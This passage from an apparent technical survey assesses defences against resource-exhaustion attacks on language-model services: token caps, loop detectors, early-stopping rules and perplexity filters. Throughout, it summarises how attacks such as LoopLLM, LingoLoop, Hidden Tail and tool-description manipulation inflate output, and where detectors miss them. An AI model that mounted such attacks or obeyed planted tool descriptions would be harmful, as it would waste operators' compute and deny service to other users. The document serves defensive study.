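CoT-Valve adjusts a model's weights along a single direction that lengthens or shortens its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average reasoning from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. TALE estimates how many tokens a question needs and states that budget in the prompt. Concise CoT asks for concise reasoning, which shortened responses by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. These methods were designed to make ordinary use cheaper, and good results on ordinary questions don't establish that they resist an attacker.

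Shortening ordinary answers can raise the amplification factor. With a cap B of 8,000, reducing L from 741 to 225 raises the maximum factor from 10.8 to 35.6, although the longest possible output is unchanged. Shortening helps against attacks if answers also stay short under attack, or if it leads the operator to lower B.

### The case for caps

The main advantage of a cap is that it doesn't classify anything, so it needs no examples of attacks and an attacker can't get past it by disguising a prompt. By contrast, Gu and colleagues cite bypass rates of 98.4% to 99.8% for the detectors tested against ReasoningBomb.

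The harm a cap does to legitimate users is also more predictable than a detector's errors, which an attacker can increase by studying the detector and adapting. The harm depends on where the operator sets the cap and how long users' answers are, not on the attacker's skill. The operator can estimate it in advance from records of ordinary use, provided those records contain uncut answers.

### What a cap leaves open

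Truncation most hurts users with difficult requests. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, but the amount of reasoning a hard question needs can't be known in advance. The harm also depends on where the inflated text appears. *Hidden Tail* uses images that make a model answer first and then emit invisible tokens, so a cap above the length of the answer removes only the invisible tokens. When an attack inflates the reasoning, the same cap may stop the model before it answers.

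A cap also doesn't limit how many requests an attacker sends. N requests can still use N × B tokens, and reaching the cap each time is enough to disrupt a small service. Dong and colleagues ran StableLM on rented cloud servers with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens throughout. They used one attacker among 10 clients on the smallest server, three among 30 on a larger one, and five among 100 on the largest. Ordinary users' answers took no longer to generate once started, but users waited much longer for them to start, and the number of requests completed per minute fell steeply.

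Capping each stage's output doesn't cap the total unless something also limits how often each stage runs. If an agent makes 20 calls and each generates the maximum of 4,096 tokens, it produces 81,920 tokens without breaking any limit. If each call also has to reread everything generated before it, the server processes another 778,240 input tokens, unless it can reuse its earlier work. An output cap doesn't count these tokens because they enter through prefill. Beyond Max Tokens, by Gu and colleagues, describes an attack that alters tool descriptions so that an agent's model keeps calling the tools. The chains exceeded 60,000 tokens and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times, while the agents still completed their tasks.

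A cap on the main model also does not limit the output of other models in the system. Another attack lengthens the reasoning of a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests or answers for safety, and multiplies its tokens by 13 to 63.

### Caps per task and resumable answers

To address several of these weaknesses, a server can give each task a single token allowance rather than lower the cap on each call. It counts every model call against that allowance, including input tokens, reasoning and guardrail checks. In the example above, an allowance of 100,000 tokens for input and output together would stop the agent during its seventh call, after at most 24,576 tokens of output. The developer can choose an allowance to suit the task, but the server still needs its own maximum, for the same reason as with single requests. It also needs limits on accounts, because an attacker can start more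 tasks.

The operator can also set different caps for different services. A captioning endpoint can stop at 128 tokens while a coding endpoint on the same hardware allows many thousands. Gu and colleagues prefer a reasoning budget that adapts to each question's difficulty over a fixed one. However, an attacker could make an easy request look hard, so an adaptive budget still needs a fixed maximum.

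Truncation does less damage if the server keeps the text when a request reaches the cap and lets the client continue from that point. A programmer whose code file stops at 8,000 tokens then loses some time but no code. Qwen Code starts the answer over instead, but continuing is cheaper because the server doesn't generate the first 8,000 tokens twice. If the server has released the key-value cache, it has to reread those tokens, which costs $0.004 at the example prices from Wang and colleagues, compared with $0.012 for generating them again.

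Very short segments would lose this advantage, because the model rereads a longer text at each continuation. Keeping the cache between segments avoids the rereading but occupies memory that other users may need. The server should count every continuation against the same task allowance. Otherwise an attacker's software can resume indefinitely, and B limits only the length of each segment.

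## Detectors for repetition and degenerate text

A repetition detector checks the text as the model generates it and ends the request once the text seems to have degenerated. An answer that starts looping at token 100 would otherwise run to the output cap, so ending it early can save most of the tokens the cap allows. Unlike a cap, a detector has to classify the text, so it will sometimes cut off a good answer or let a loop continue.

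### Why models get stuck

Once a phrase has appeared a few times in a model's output, each repetition makes another more likely. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of resource consumption threats, link this to parts of the network that copy text. Induction heads in the attention mechanism find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Neurons in the middle layers respond to repeated patterns, and neurons in higher layers amplify the copying. The survey also says that a model falls back on repeating earlier text when it has no plausible continuation. This helps explain why loops occur without an attacker.

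Loops also change the model's uncertainty about the next token, which entropy measures:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 2.08. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is 0.056. When a model repeats text in a loop, the earlier repetitions make the next token almost certain, so entropy is low.

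Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopLLM* that when a model continued a text that already contained a short phrase more than three times, entropy soon fell below 0.05. In chat models, up to 50 repetitions in the user's message hardly changed entropy, but a few repetitions in the model's own answer brought it close to zero. A detector should examine the answer, because a repetitive prompt doesn't reliably cause a repetitive response.

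### Preventing repetition instead of stopping it

Generation software commonly offers two controls that discourage loops. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. A ban on repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens) gives a token zero probability if it would complete an n-gram already in the text. Neither control ends the answer, so the model can continue with different text.

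In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested both controls on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 100 images and capping answers at 1,024 tokens. Their attack slightly alters images to make a vision-language model repeat itself.

| Setting | Mean tokens, ordinary image | Verbose image | LingoLoop image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.05 (default) | 67.8 | 328.1 | 1,024 |
| Penalty of 1.10 | 66.0 | 264.6 | 1,024 |
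| Penalty of 1.15 | 81.1 | 445.5 | 1,024 |
| Penalty of 1.05 and a ban on repeated pairs | 206.6 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The ban on repeated token pairs tripled the length of ordinary captions and pushed the older verbose images to the cap as well. Fu and colleagues suggest that models needed longer phrasing to avoid the forbidden pairs. A text with no repeated pair can't contain a longer repeated sequence, so the 1,024-token answers in the last row were not literal loops. The ban removed the repetition that a detector would have used as evidence, and it didn't save any tokens on the attack images.

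It would also ruin many legitimate answers. A stock list could include the phrase "in stock" only once, and a program could not call the same function twice in the same way. Milder penalties do less harm but don't reliably prevent loops. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found 2,388 inputs that made eight models, including GPT-4o, repeat themselves up to the output limit, and reports that loops remained easy to trigger with the default penalties on.

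Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, has mixed results as a defense. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.2 reduced the success rate of LoopLLM's text attack from 84% to 61% on GLM4-9B and from 74% to 41% on Mistral-7B, but a temperature that high often makes ordinary text worse. LingoLoop images still led to outputs averaging more than 1,000 tokens at every temperature from 0.5 to 1.0.

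### Five signals

Detection leaves the model's choices alone and acts only when the text looks degenerate. The main signals are:

| Signal | Definition | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-gram ratio | 1 − D/(T − n + 1), where T is the number of tokens and D the number of distinct n-grams | Ratio above a threshold |
| Compression ratio | Original size divided by compressed size | Ratio above a threshold |
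| Repeated suffix | The last k × p tokens consist of one p-token sequence, k times over | Any such p up to a chosen maximum |
| Windowed entropy | Mean of H over the last w tokens | Mean below a threshold |
| Activation classifier | A small trained network that reads the model's internal activity | Estimated probability of a loop above a threshold |

The first three need only the tokens, so they are easy to compute by hand for a short example. Suppose a price list has the row "size 1 steel bolt with zinc coating in boxes of fifty pieces", which is 12 tokens if each word or number counts as one. The legitimate list has ten such rows, for sizes 1 to 10. In the looping version, the model gets stuck and writes the size 1 row ten times.

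Both passages have 120 tokens, so each has 117 four-token sequences. The loop has only 12 distinct sequences, so its ratio is 1 − 12/117, or 90%. The list has 46, because four of every 12 consecutive sequences include the changing number, so its ratio is 61%.

To calculate the compression ratio, suppose a compressor uses one unit for each new token. It replaces any stretch of at least three tokens that has occurred before with a two-unit pointer, which records where to copy from and how much to copy. The gzip format uses the same idea. The loop shrinks to 12 tokens and one pointer, or 14 units, so its compression ratio is 8.6. The list takes 40 units because each new size interrupts the copying, so its ratio is 3.

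| Passage | Repeated 4-gram ratio | Compression ratio | Exact repeats at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list, ten different sizes | 61% | 3.0 | None |
| Same row ten times | 90% | 8.6 | 10 |

The 4-gram ratio is less reliable than the gap between the list and the loop suggests. As the list gets longer, its ratio approaches 67%, and with 20-token rows it would approach 80%. Under the image attack that Xing and colleagues tested on InternVL3, the average was 66%, so a threshold low enough to flag a typical attacked answer would also flag a long price list. The compression ratio separates long passages better. With this compressor, the list's ratio can never exceed 4, while the loop's ratio keeps rising with length, although in real compressors it eventually levels off because they limit the length of a pointer.

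Suffix matching separates the two passages perfectly, but many real loops are not exact. Yu and colleagues' definition of a loop allows small variations, such as a new variable or file name in each cycle. In one example, Llama 2 kept repeating instructions for creating a database table and changed only the table's name. That text has the same structure as the price list, so a suffix matcher would let both through, and a matcher that tolerates one changed token per cycle would stop both. The two texts differ in whether the user wanted the rows, which no repetition measure can determine.

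Exact matching also produces false alarms. A data file may legitimately contain hundreds of identical rows of zeros, and a divider in a text table may be a long run of hyphens.

Low entropy is also an ambiguous sign of degenerate text. When a model transcribes a document or quotes a passage from the prompt, it should assign a probability near 1 to each next token, even though the user needs every word.

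### How much text to examine

A detector that scores the whole answer is slow to catch a loop that starts late, because thousands of normal tokens dilute the repeated ones. Most rules therefore check only the most recent w tokens. The table below applies an 80% threshold on the 4-gram ratio, assuming no repetition in the text before the loop or in the rest of the answer that contains the ten-row price list.

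| Window (tokens) | Tokens of a 12-token loop before the alarm | Longest cycle it can catch | Highest ratio from the ten-row price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 109 | 23 tokens | 61% |
| 400 | 333 | 79 tokens | 18% |
| 1,000 | 813 | 199 tokens | 7% |

With a short window, fewer tokens are wasted before the detector stops a loop, but it misses loops made of whole paragraphs because too few cycles fit in the window. A long window catches longer cycles and avoids flagging brief, legitimate repetition, such as a chorus or a small table. It doesn't help someone who needs a 500-row price list, because the list fills any of these windows and has a ratio of about 67% in the longest one.

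With suffix matching, the operator chooses the number of repeats, k, instead of a window. The detector raises an alarm after k × p tokens of looping, where p is the cycle length. Requiring five repeats stops a 12-token loop after 60 tokens and a 200-token loop after 1,000. Raising k to 20 would avoid false alarms on most small tables with identical rows, but the 200-token loop would then run for 4,000 tokens, nearly all of a 4,096-token cap. The operator can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum amount of repeated text as well as a minimum number of cycles, so that twenty repeats of a single hyphen pass but five repeats of a long paragraph do not.

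### What the checks cost

An n-gram counter needs about one table lookup per new token. A suffix matcher that considers cycles of up to 200 tokens can keep a running count for each possible cycle length, which takes 200 comparisons per token. Both amounts are negligible compared with the billions of operations a large model performs to generate that token. A compression check reprocesses its whole window each time it runs, so an operator would probably run it once every hundred tokens or so.

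Li and colleagues propose stopping generation when entropy settles at a low level. Tracking entropy in real time would probably add little computation, although they warn that the added computation would be substantial. The server already calculates the probabilities to pick a token. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, computing the entropy takes perhaps half a million more operations, while a pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion. Moving the result around inside the serving software may add more overhead than the calculation itself, but overhead is not a good reason to dismiss the idea.

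Li and colleagues did not test it, so how well it would work is less certain. They report average output entropies of 0.278 for ordinary prompts, 0.147 for attacks that repeat a phrase and 0.082 for attacks that repeat a single token. These averages are well separated, but the false-positive rate also depends on how much individual answers vary.

### The case detectors should catch

One version of LoopLLM makes a model repeat a single token, and the other makes it repeat a short phrase. Li and colleagues tested both on 12 open models, with maximum output lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Ordinary prompts produced answers averaging 188 to 353 tokens. The single-token version exceeded 90% of the maximum length, the paper's headline figure, on eight models and reached between 70% and 83% on the other four. Prompts prepared on open models also worked on some commercial ones: 43% succeeded against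 DeepSeek-V3 and 37% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers tried one simple defense that stops generation when the same token repeats too many times in a row. They counted a prompt as successful if more than one in eight of its trials reached the 1,024-token cap.

| Model | What the attack repeats | Successful prompts, without → with rule | Mean tokens, without → with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
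| Llama3-8B | One token | 93% → 14% | 981 → 439 |
| Llama3-8B | A phrase | 79% → 76% | 887 → 872 |
| Llama2-7B | One token | 92% → 17% | 988 → 489 |
| Llama2-7B | A phrase | 75% → 74% | 853 → 846 |

The rule cut Llama3-8B's average output under single-token loops to 439 tokens, not far above the 353 of ordinary answers, but it did almost nothing against repeated phrases. Li and colleagues conclude that repeated phrases are harder to detect, but their rule could only find cycles one token long, and the phrase they tested had five tokens. A suffix matcher that checks cycles of up to ten tokens and requires ten repeats would stop an exact loop of that phrase after 50 tokens. The test is therefore good evidence for checking several cycle lengths, but only weak evidence that phrase loops can escape a competent detector. Li and colleagues also don't report a false-positive rate.

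### Detecting loops from inside the model

Yu and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's internal activity instead of its words. For each token, the detector records which neurons in the model's feed-forward layers are active. It then compares this pattern with those of other tokens in the sequence and keeps the highest similarity, measured as the share of neurons in the same state. This similarity stayed around 0.85 in ordinary text and rose above 0.95 in loops. A small neural network uses these scores to classify whether the model is looping.

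This approach could catch loops in which a name or number changes, because the model may process each cycle in much the same way. The researchers trained the detector on 80% of a set of 3,400 prompts and tested it on the rest. The set contained 1,200 prompts that caused loops, 1,200 that had failed to, and 1,000 ordinary ones from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Averaged over six open models, the detector had an accuracy of 95.24%, a false-positive rate of 2.59% and a recall of 82.9%. Recall ranged from 50% on Llama2-13B to 100% on Vicuna-7B. Accuracy is a poor guide here because loops made up only about a tenth of the test cases, so the detector still reached 95.2% accuracy on Llama2-13B while missing half of them.

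If 0.1% of requests were looping attacks and no ordinary answers looped, only about 3% of this detector's alarms would be correct. It would also cut short about 25,900 of every million legitimate answers. The detector starts checking only at 400 tokens, and 78% of ShareGPT responses are shorter than that. Yu and colleagues don't state whether the 2.59% false-positive rate includes answers too short to be checked. If it does, the rate among longer answers could be several times higher.

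Starting the checks at 400 tokens also delays the detection of early loops. If a loop begins at token 50, the model generates about 350 tokens of it before the first check. Stopping at token 400 would still cut the output by 80% if it would otherwise reach the 2,000-token limit used in the experiments. The researchers don't report how quickly the detector raises an alarm when a loop begins later.

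Each check took 0.36 milliseconds on average. Yu and colleagues compare this with the 14 to 25 milliseconds GPT-4o takes per token, which gives an overhead of 1.4% to 2.6% for one conversation. But a busy server generates tokens for many requests in a single step, and 50 separate checks would take 18 milliseconds, so the server would need to run them together to keep the overhead low.

Storing the patterns also takes memory. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these neurons each, so one token's pattern takes about 57 kilobytes at one bit per neuron. Keeping the patterns of all earlier tokens would take about 44% as much memory as the key-value cache at its usual 16-bit precision. On a server where long answers already risk filling the cache, this could cause some of the queueing that the defense is supposed to prevent. Keeping only recent patterns would use less memory, but the detector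 would then miss longer cycles.

### Loops caused by images

The LingoLoop experiments show how persistent an image-induced loop can be. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote captions of about 68 tokens for ordinary MS-COCO pictures. Fu and colleagues prepared their attack images with a limit of 2,048 tokens, then raised the limit without changing the images. Average output grew to 7,246 tokens under a limit of about 8,000 and to 23,845 under a limit of about 32,000, or 352 times the ordinary length. Other models were less affected. For example, InternVL3-8B averaged 554 tokens under a 1,024-token limit, compared with 76 for ordinary pictures.

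The researchers then tested a filter that flags an answer if any n-gram occurs more than five times. It caught 68% of 50 attacked outputs with three-token sequences, 56% with four-token sequences and 36% with seven-token sequences. They conclude that no single n works against every loop. The 1,024-token output cap may explain some of the misses, because a 250-token cycle can start at most five times within it, too few for the cycle alone to trigger the filter. With a higher cap, the filter would catch that cycle after about 1,250 tokens. Fu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary answers the filter flagged, and a three-token phrase could easily occur six times in a long ordinary answer.

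They also tried to detect the attack from the size of the model's internal vectors, which shrinks when the model loops. The strictest threshold caught 38% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary images, or two of the 50 tested. A looser one caught 88% of attacks but wrongly flagged 58% of ordinary images. This signal is cruder than the similarity patterns that Yu and colleagues use. How well the similarity detector works on LingoLoop images is unknown, because nobody in either study tested it on them.

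Two families of safety guardrail models classified all 50 attacked outputs as harmless, which is reasonable because the text was only repetitive. When the researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro that an output was abnormal and asked for the cause, both attributed it to an internal fault every time, even when given the altered image. This is a reason not to use a model's diagnosis to decide whether to punish an account.

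### When the repeated tokens are invisible

Blocking one known special token would not be enough to stop the hidden padding in *Hidden Tail*, because the attack doesn't depend on a particular token. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with six different special tokens on Qwen2.5-VL, including ones that mark objects and the corners of boxes in a picture. On average, the model generated 1,715 tokens, of which the user could see 165.

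A detector that reads only the displayed text gets a normal answer of 165 tokens and misses more than 1,500 extra control symbols, which a detector reading token IDs inside the server can detect. If one symbol repeats, the simple rule from the LoopLLM test should stop the generation. Where the detector runs therefore matters more here than how sophisticated it is. A gateway between the server and the user can catch visible loops by reading the text as it arrives and closing the connection, but it may receive the text only after the server has removed the control symbols.

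The server can also limit how many control symbols an answer may contain. The limit should depend on the task, since hundreds of box markers are unnecessary in a plain caption but needed to give the position of every car in a parking lot.

### Repetition without repeated words

All the text-based signals depend on the model reusing the same tokens, so they can miss an answer that repeats one point in different words, such as "The bolt fits. Its diameter is correct. Nothing about the size would prevent it from going in." Here the 4-gram ratio is zero, no suffix repeats, and a compressor saves almost nothing. A model could continue in this way for thousands of tokens.

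Entropy may not reveal the padding either. Li and colleagues also tested an older attack, LLMEffiChecker, which raised the average answer length on Llama3-8B from 353 to 1,486 tokens. The average output entropy under this attack was 0.263, close to the 0.278 for ordinary prompts. An activation classifier might detect repeated ideas even when the wording changes, but the loops Yu and colleagues tested repeated highly similar text, so their results don't show that it would. In one simulated service, a loop detector caught fewer than 5% of attacks whose repetition was not verbatim.

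## Stopping generation early when more text adds little

A value-based stopping rule ends generation when further text seems unlikely to improve the result, however varied and fluent that text is. It can therefore stop output that a repetition detector can miss, such as one point reworded a hundred times. Researchers have developed these rules mainly for reasoning models, because the server can end the reasoning and still let the model write an answer.

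The waste that early stopping targets is large even without an attacker. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-4B on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Correct attempts averaged about 12,000 tokens, while incorrect ones averaged more than 25,000.

### How a rule decides

Most rules check the reasoning at natural breaks, such as a new paragraph or the word "Wait". At each break, the server copies the text so far and adds a phrase that prompts the model for a final answer. If this trial answer satisfies the rule, the server ends the reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the answer and the model continues reasoning.

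The simplest rule stops generation when successive trial answers agree. If the answers are 12, 18, 18 and 18, a rule that requires three matching answers stops at the fourth check. But a model can repeat a wrong answer. When Hosseini and colleagues applied a rule of this kind, Answer Convergence, to Qwen3-14B, accuracy on AIME fell from 76.0% to 41.9%. *SABER* (2026) uses a stricter test. It disturbs the reasoning and stops generation only once the reasoning remains stable. The method generates these disturbances itself, so passing the test doesn't show that the reasoning would withstand an attacker.

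A confidence rule stops generation when the model assigns a high enough probability to its trial answer. If the answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94, their mean is 0.96, so a rule with a threshold of 0.95 stops. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) supports this approach with 480 attempts at AIME problems, in which the expected gain from further reasoning fell sharply as confidence rose. However, *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and that longer reasoning worsens their overconfidence.

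A probe is a small network that takes the model's internal activity as input and estimates the probability that the current answer is correct. If the estimate is 95% and accurate, more reasoning can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most five percentage points. Training a probe requires many problems with known answers, and the probe may not work on other kinds of problems.

Finally, a judge model can read the reasoning and label it useful or excessive, which requires a definition of "excessive". *When Reasoning Goes Astray* counts the episodes in which a model checks, revises or restarts earlier work. Up to five count as effective reflection if they make progress. More than five count as excessive if the later ones keep returning to the same doubts. A judge can also use a lot of compute. One that rereads the whole trace every 1,000 tokens will have read 55,000 tokens by the time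 the trace reaches 10,000. Judges can also miss excessive reasoning that looks careful. One that Miao and colleagues tested missed up to 65.6% of attack traces.

### Conformal Thinking

The same confidence score can correspond to different error rates for different models and tasks, so a threshold of 0.95 doesn't mean an error rate of 5%. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) calculate the thresholds from an acceptable error rate chosen by the operator and a set of problems with known answers.

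The method uses two thresholds. It stops when confidence rises above an upper threshold, which saves tokens on problems the model has probably solved. It also stops when confidence falls below a lower threshold, which saves tokens on problems the model probably can't solve. The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its budget:

λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens generated so far and B is the token budget. The threshold rises from about l to about u. The parameter c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets where in the budget the rise occurs. With B = 32,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.0005 and s = 0.5, the model needs a confidence of about 2% to continue at 8,000 tokens, 45% at 16,000 and 88% at 24,000. If its confidence stays at 40%, it stops after about 15,600 tokens, just under half the budget.

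The risk for the upper threshold is the share of problems on which the model stops confidently with a wrong answer, including mistakes that more reasoning would not have fixed. The risk for the lower threshold is the share of trial answers from the stopping point to the end of the budget that would have been correct.

This second measure gives little weight to late solutions. Suppose the rule stops at step 6 of 10 and the correct answer would have appeared only at step 10. One of the five answers from steps 6 to 10 is correct, so the loss is only 0.2, even though the user never gets the solution. If every wrongly stopped problem were like this, a risk of 2% would mean that 10% of problems lost their solution.

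Calibration has four steps:

1. Run the model on n problems with known answers and record its confidence and trial answer at each break.
2. For each candidate threshold, calculate the average loss, r, that the rule would have caused.
3. Add a margin for the limited sample, giving r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).
4. Reject any threshold for which this total exceeds the target risk, ε, and choose the one that wastes the fewest tokens from those that remain.

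The aim is to keep the true risk at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50 problems and δ = 5%, the margin alone is 17 percentage points, so the operator can't set ε below 17%. A 2% target would need about 3,750 problems even if the rule made no mistakes on them, although tighter statistical bounds would need fewer. The formula also covers only one threshold chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues note that searching many thresholds requires a larger margin, but they used the simpler one in their experiments.

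The method was tested with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, using 40 random splits that each set aside 50 problems for calibration. The risk on new problems generally stayed below the target with the margin, but many runs exceeded the target without it, especially for the lower threshold.

The researchers present the savings as curves over a range of error targets rather than as a single percentage. When three quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, confidence in many runs never rose high enough to stop them, so they used the whole budget. In those cases, adding the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy.

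### Savings on easy and hard questions

Hosseini and colleagues give figures for their own method, CoDE-Stop, which also has two ways to stop. One is high confidence. The other is a score that accumulates whenever confidence is low and not improving, with more weight on early steps. Across four models, it cut reasoning tokens by 25% to 50%, while average accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 5.2 percentage points. The results for Qwen3-14B show how uneven the effect can be:

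| Benchmark | Mean tokens, full → early stop | Tokens saved | Accuracy, full → early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,668 → 721 | 57% | 96.7% → 95.8% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 4,878 → 2,723 | 44% | 95.3% → 94.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 15,137 → 10,589 | 30% | 76.0% → 68.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8,447 → 3,116 | 63% | 65.2% → 54.2% |

Scores fell by 7.7 and 11.0 points on the two harder benchmarks and by about one point on the easier ones. This pattern doesn't hold for every model. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the rule saved only 10% of tokens, but 5.0 points on MATH500.

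The token counts in the table include the trial answers, which can use more tokens than the rule saves. On the DeepSeek model, the Think or Not method shortened the reasoning by about 2%, but its trial answers doubled the total tokens generated.

CoDE-Stop would also need some adjustment before an open service could use it. Hosseini and colleagues scaled its threshold for unproductive reasoning to the average reasoning length on each benchmark, but a server usually doesn't know what kind of problem a new request contains.

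### Who bears the loss

Suppose a service receives 9,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. Without early stopping, the model uses an average of 2,000 reasoning tokens on each easy question and 12,000 on each hard one, or 30 million in total. A stopping rule saves half the tokens on easy questions and a quarter on hard ones, for a total saving of 12 million tokens, or 40%. It also stops the model before it reaches the right answer on 2% of the hard questions.

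The service therefore loses 20 correct answers, or 0.2% of all requests, so average accuracy barely changes. But all 20 losses affect people with hard problems. Someone who submits 50 hard problems a month loses one correct answer on average, and has a 64% chance of losing at least one if the losses are independent. The losses probably aren't independent, because the rule is most likely to fail on problems where the right answer arrives late. A researcher who works on such problems could lose correct answers on far more than 2% of them, while someone who asks only easy questions gets faster answers with no loss of accuracy.

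At $1.50 per million output tokens, the rule saves $18, or 90 cents per lost answer. At OpenAI's price of $50, it saves $600, or $30 per lost answer. On a flat-fee plan, the provider keeps the savings, while the user gets the wrong answer. The user may not notice, since a wrong answer from early stopping can look as finished as a correct one. An operator can reduce the harm by labelling answers it stopped early and letting users request the full reasoning.

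### Why savings don't establish a defense

The 40% saving is an average over ordinary questions, and an attacker can choose requests on which early stopping saves nothing. If 100 attack requests each reach a 32,000-token cap, they add 3.2 million tokens. This raises the load by 11% without early stopping and by 18% with it, because ordinary requests use fewer tokens when stopped early. The service still generates fewer tokens in total, so it has more room to absorb an attack, unless the operator uses the savings to buy less hardware.

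Gu and colleagues describe the same problem in other systems that adjust their computation to each input, including networks that skip their later layers on easy inputs. An attacker can force inputs through the path that uses more computation, which cancels the savings. Under sustained load, such a system may even use more computation than one that does the same work for every input. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most methods for reducing excessive reasoning were designed for efficiency and help against attacks only indirectly.

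The statistical guarantee in Conformal Thinking doesn't close this gap, because it assumes that future requests come from the same population as the calibration problems, and an attacker deliberately sends different ones. If one ordinary problem in a thousand keeps the model running to its budget, it hardly affects the calibration, but an attacker can send only problems like that one. Even without an attacker, the lower threshold no longer controlled its risk reliably when Wang and colleagues calibrated on problems with short reasoning and tested on problems with longer reasoning. The upper threshold was more reliable, and both did well when the researchers switched between mathematics and science questions. The researchers acknowledge that a change in the mix of requests tends to break any guarantee of this kind.

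Another limitation is that the guarantee bounds errors caused by stopping, while an operator under attack needs a bound on tokens. Attackers who send their own requests don't care whether the answers are right. Errors do matter in a planted attack, which could raise or lower the model's confidence and make the rule cut off an honest user's answer too soon.

Some attacks look vulnerable to early stopping. If a model has found the right answer and keeps rechecking it, its confidence may already be high enough to stop. If an attack keeps the model uncertain, a threshold for progress could end the reasoning well before the cap. But CoDE-Stop would never end reasoning in which confidence stays at 0.7, because that is below its confidence threshold of at least 0.9 and doesn't count as unproductive either. An attack that induces frequent reflection could also trigger more checks and raise the overhead.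 None of these rules would stop the hidden padding in *Hidden Tail*, which comes after the answer, and a novel or transcription has no intermediate answer to check.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hosseini and colleagues tested their rules against an attack, and there is no known direct test of a confidence-based or stability-based rule on inflated reasoning. The closest experiment is in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*. Its method, RADAR, tracks how a model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output to predict whether the reasoning will become excessive or start to loop. In successful attacks that didn't directly manipulate the output, the predicted probability passed 50% after an average of 75 to 997 tokens, depending on the attack. Repetition began later, at an average of 994 to 4,447 tokens.

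A server could use this warning to stop early, but RADAR instead adjusts the model's attention and lets it continue. Across five models, this reduced the share of attacked answers that ended in loops from 37.0% to 27.2%, while average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. For Recur, the attack designed specifically to cause excessive reflection, the loop rate fell only from 16% to 12%. These rates don't show how many tokens RADAR saved, and the experiment didn't compare it with any early-exit rule.

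The warning would also cause false alarms if a server used it to stop requests. At the 50% threshold, it distinguished harmful from ordinary reasoning with 75% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. Stopping generation on some of these apparent mistakes may still save tokens. In one case, a model solved a simple weight problem correctly, then spent most of its 2,583 tokens inventing reasons to doubt the numbers before stopping on its own. RADAR flagged this kind of reasoning as excessive, although the attack had failed to cause a loop.

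Early stopping therefore needs a hard token cap as a backup. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) combines the two ideas differently. The model reasons under a fixed budget, and a calibrated rule then determines whether its answer is reliable enough to return. The budget limits the computation used by each request even under attack, while the calibration limits wrong answers as long as requests resemble the calibration set. Even so, when Miao and colleagues tested early termination on a simulated server, new attack requests took up the freed capacity and left the server busier than before.

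## Filtering prompts and purifying images before generation

An input filter examines a prompt or image before the model starts generating, then rejects it, alters it or passes it on. Caps, loop detectors and early-stopping rules take effect only once generation has started. Rejecting an attack saves nearly all the computation it would have used. Filtering reduces the number of attacks that reach the model, but any that get through can still run to the output cap.

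Suppose 90 of 100 requests are ordinary and average 500 output tokens, while the other ten are attacks that each reach a cap of 8,000. The model generates 125,000 tokens in total. A filter that stops nine of the attacks reduces this to 53,000. If the attacker then finds a kind of request that always passes the filter, the total returns to 125,000.

### Perplexity filters

Some attacks add a string of characters that a computer search has found to lengthen answers. Such strings usually look like gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity:

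PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to each token after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4. If every token has a probability of 0.02%, it is 5,000. The filter needs only one parallel pass over the prompt and generates no text, so it takes little compute, especially with a small model.

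*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the perplexity of three kinds of attack. GCG-DoS uses computed gibberish, AutoDoS uses fluent prompts written by a program, and P-DoS is the fine-tuning attack described earlier.

| Prompts | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| GCG-DoS | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| P-DoS | 249 | 287 | 197 |
| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

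A perplexity threshold of 100 would separate the averages for GCG-DoS and P-DoS from the averages for ordinary prompts. These figures and Zhang and colleagues' summary table indicate that perplexity filtering is effective against both attacks, although their discussion calls it ineffective. The filter fails against AutoDoS, whose prompts are more predictable than ordinary ones. An operator could also reject prompts with unusually low perplexity, but that could block standard contracts and famous quotations, which are highly predictable.

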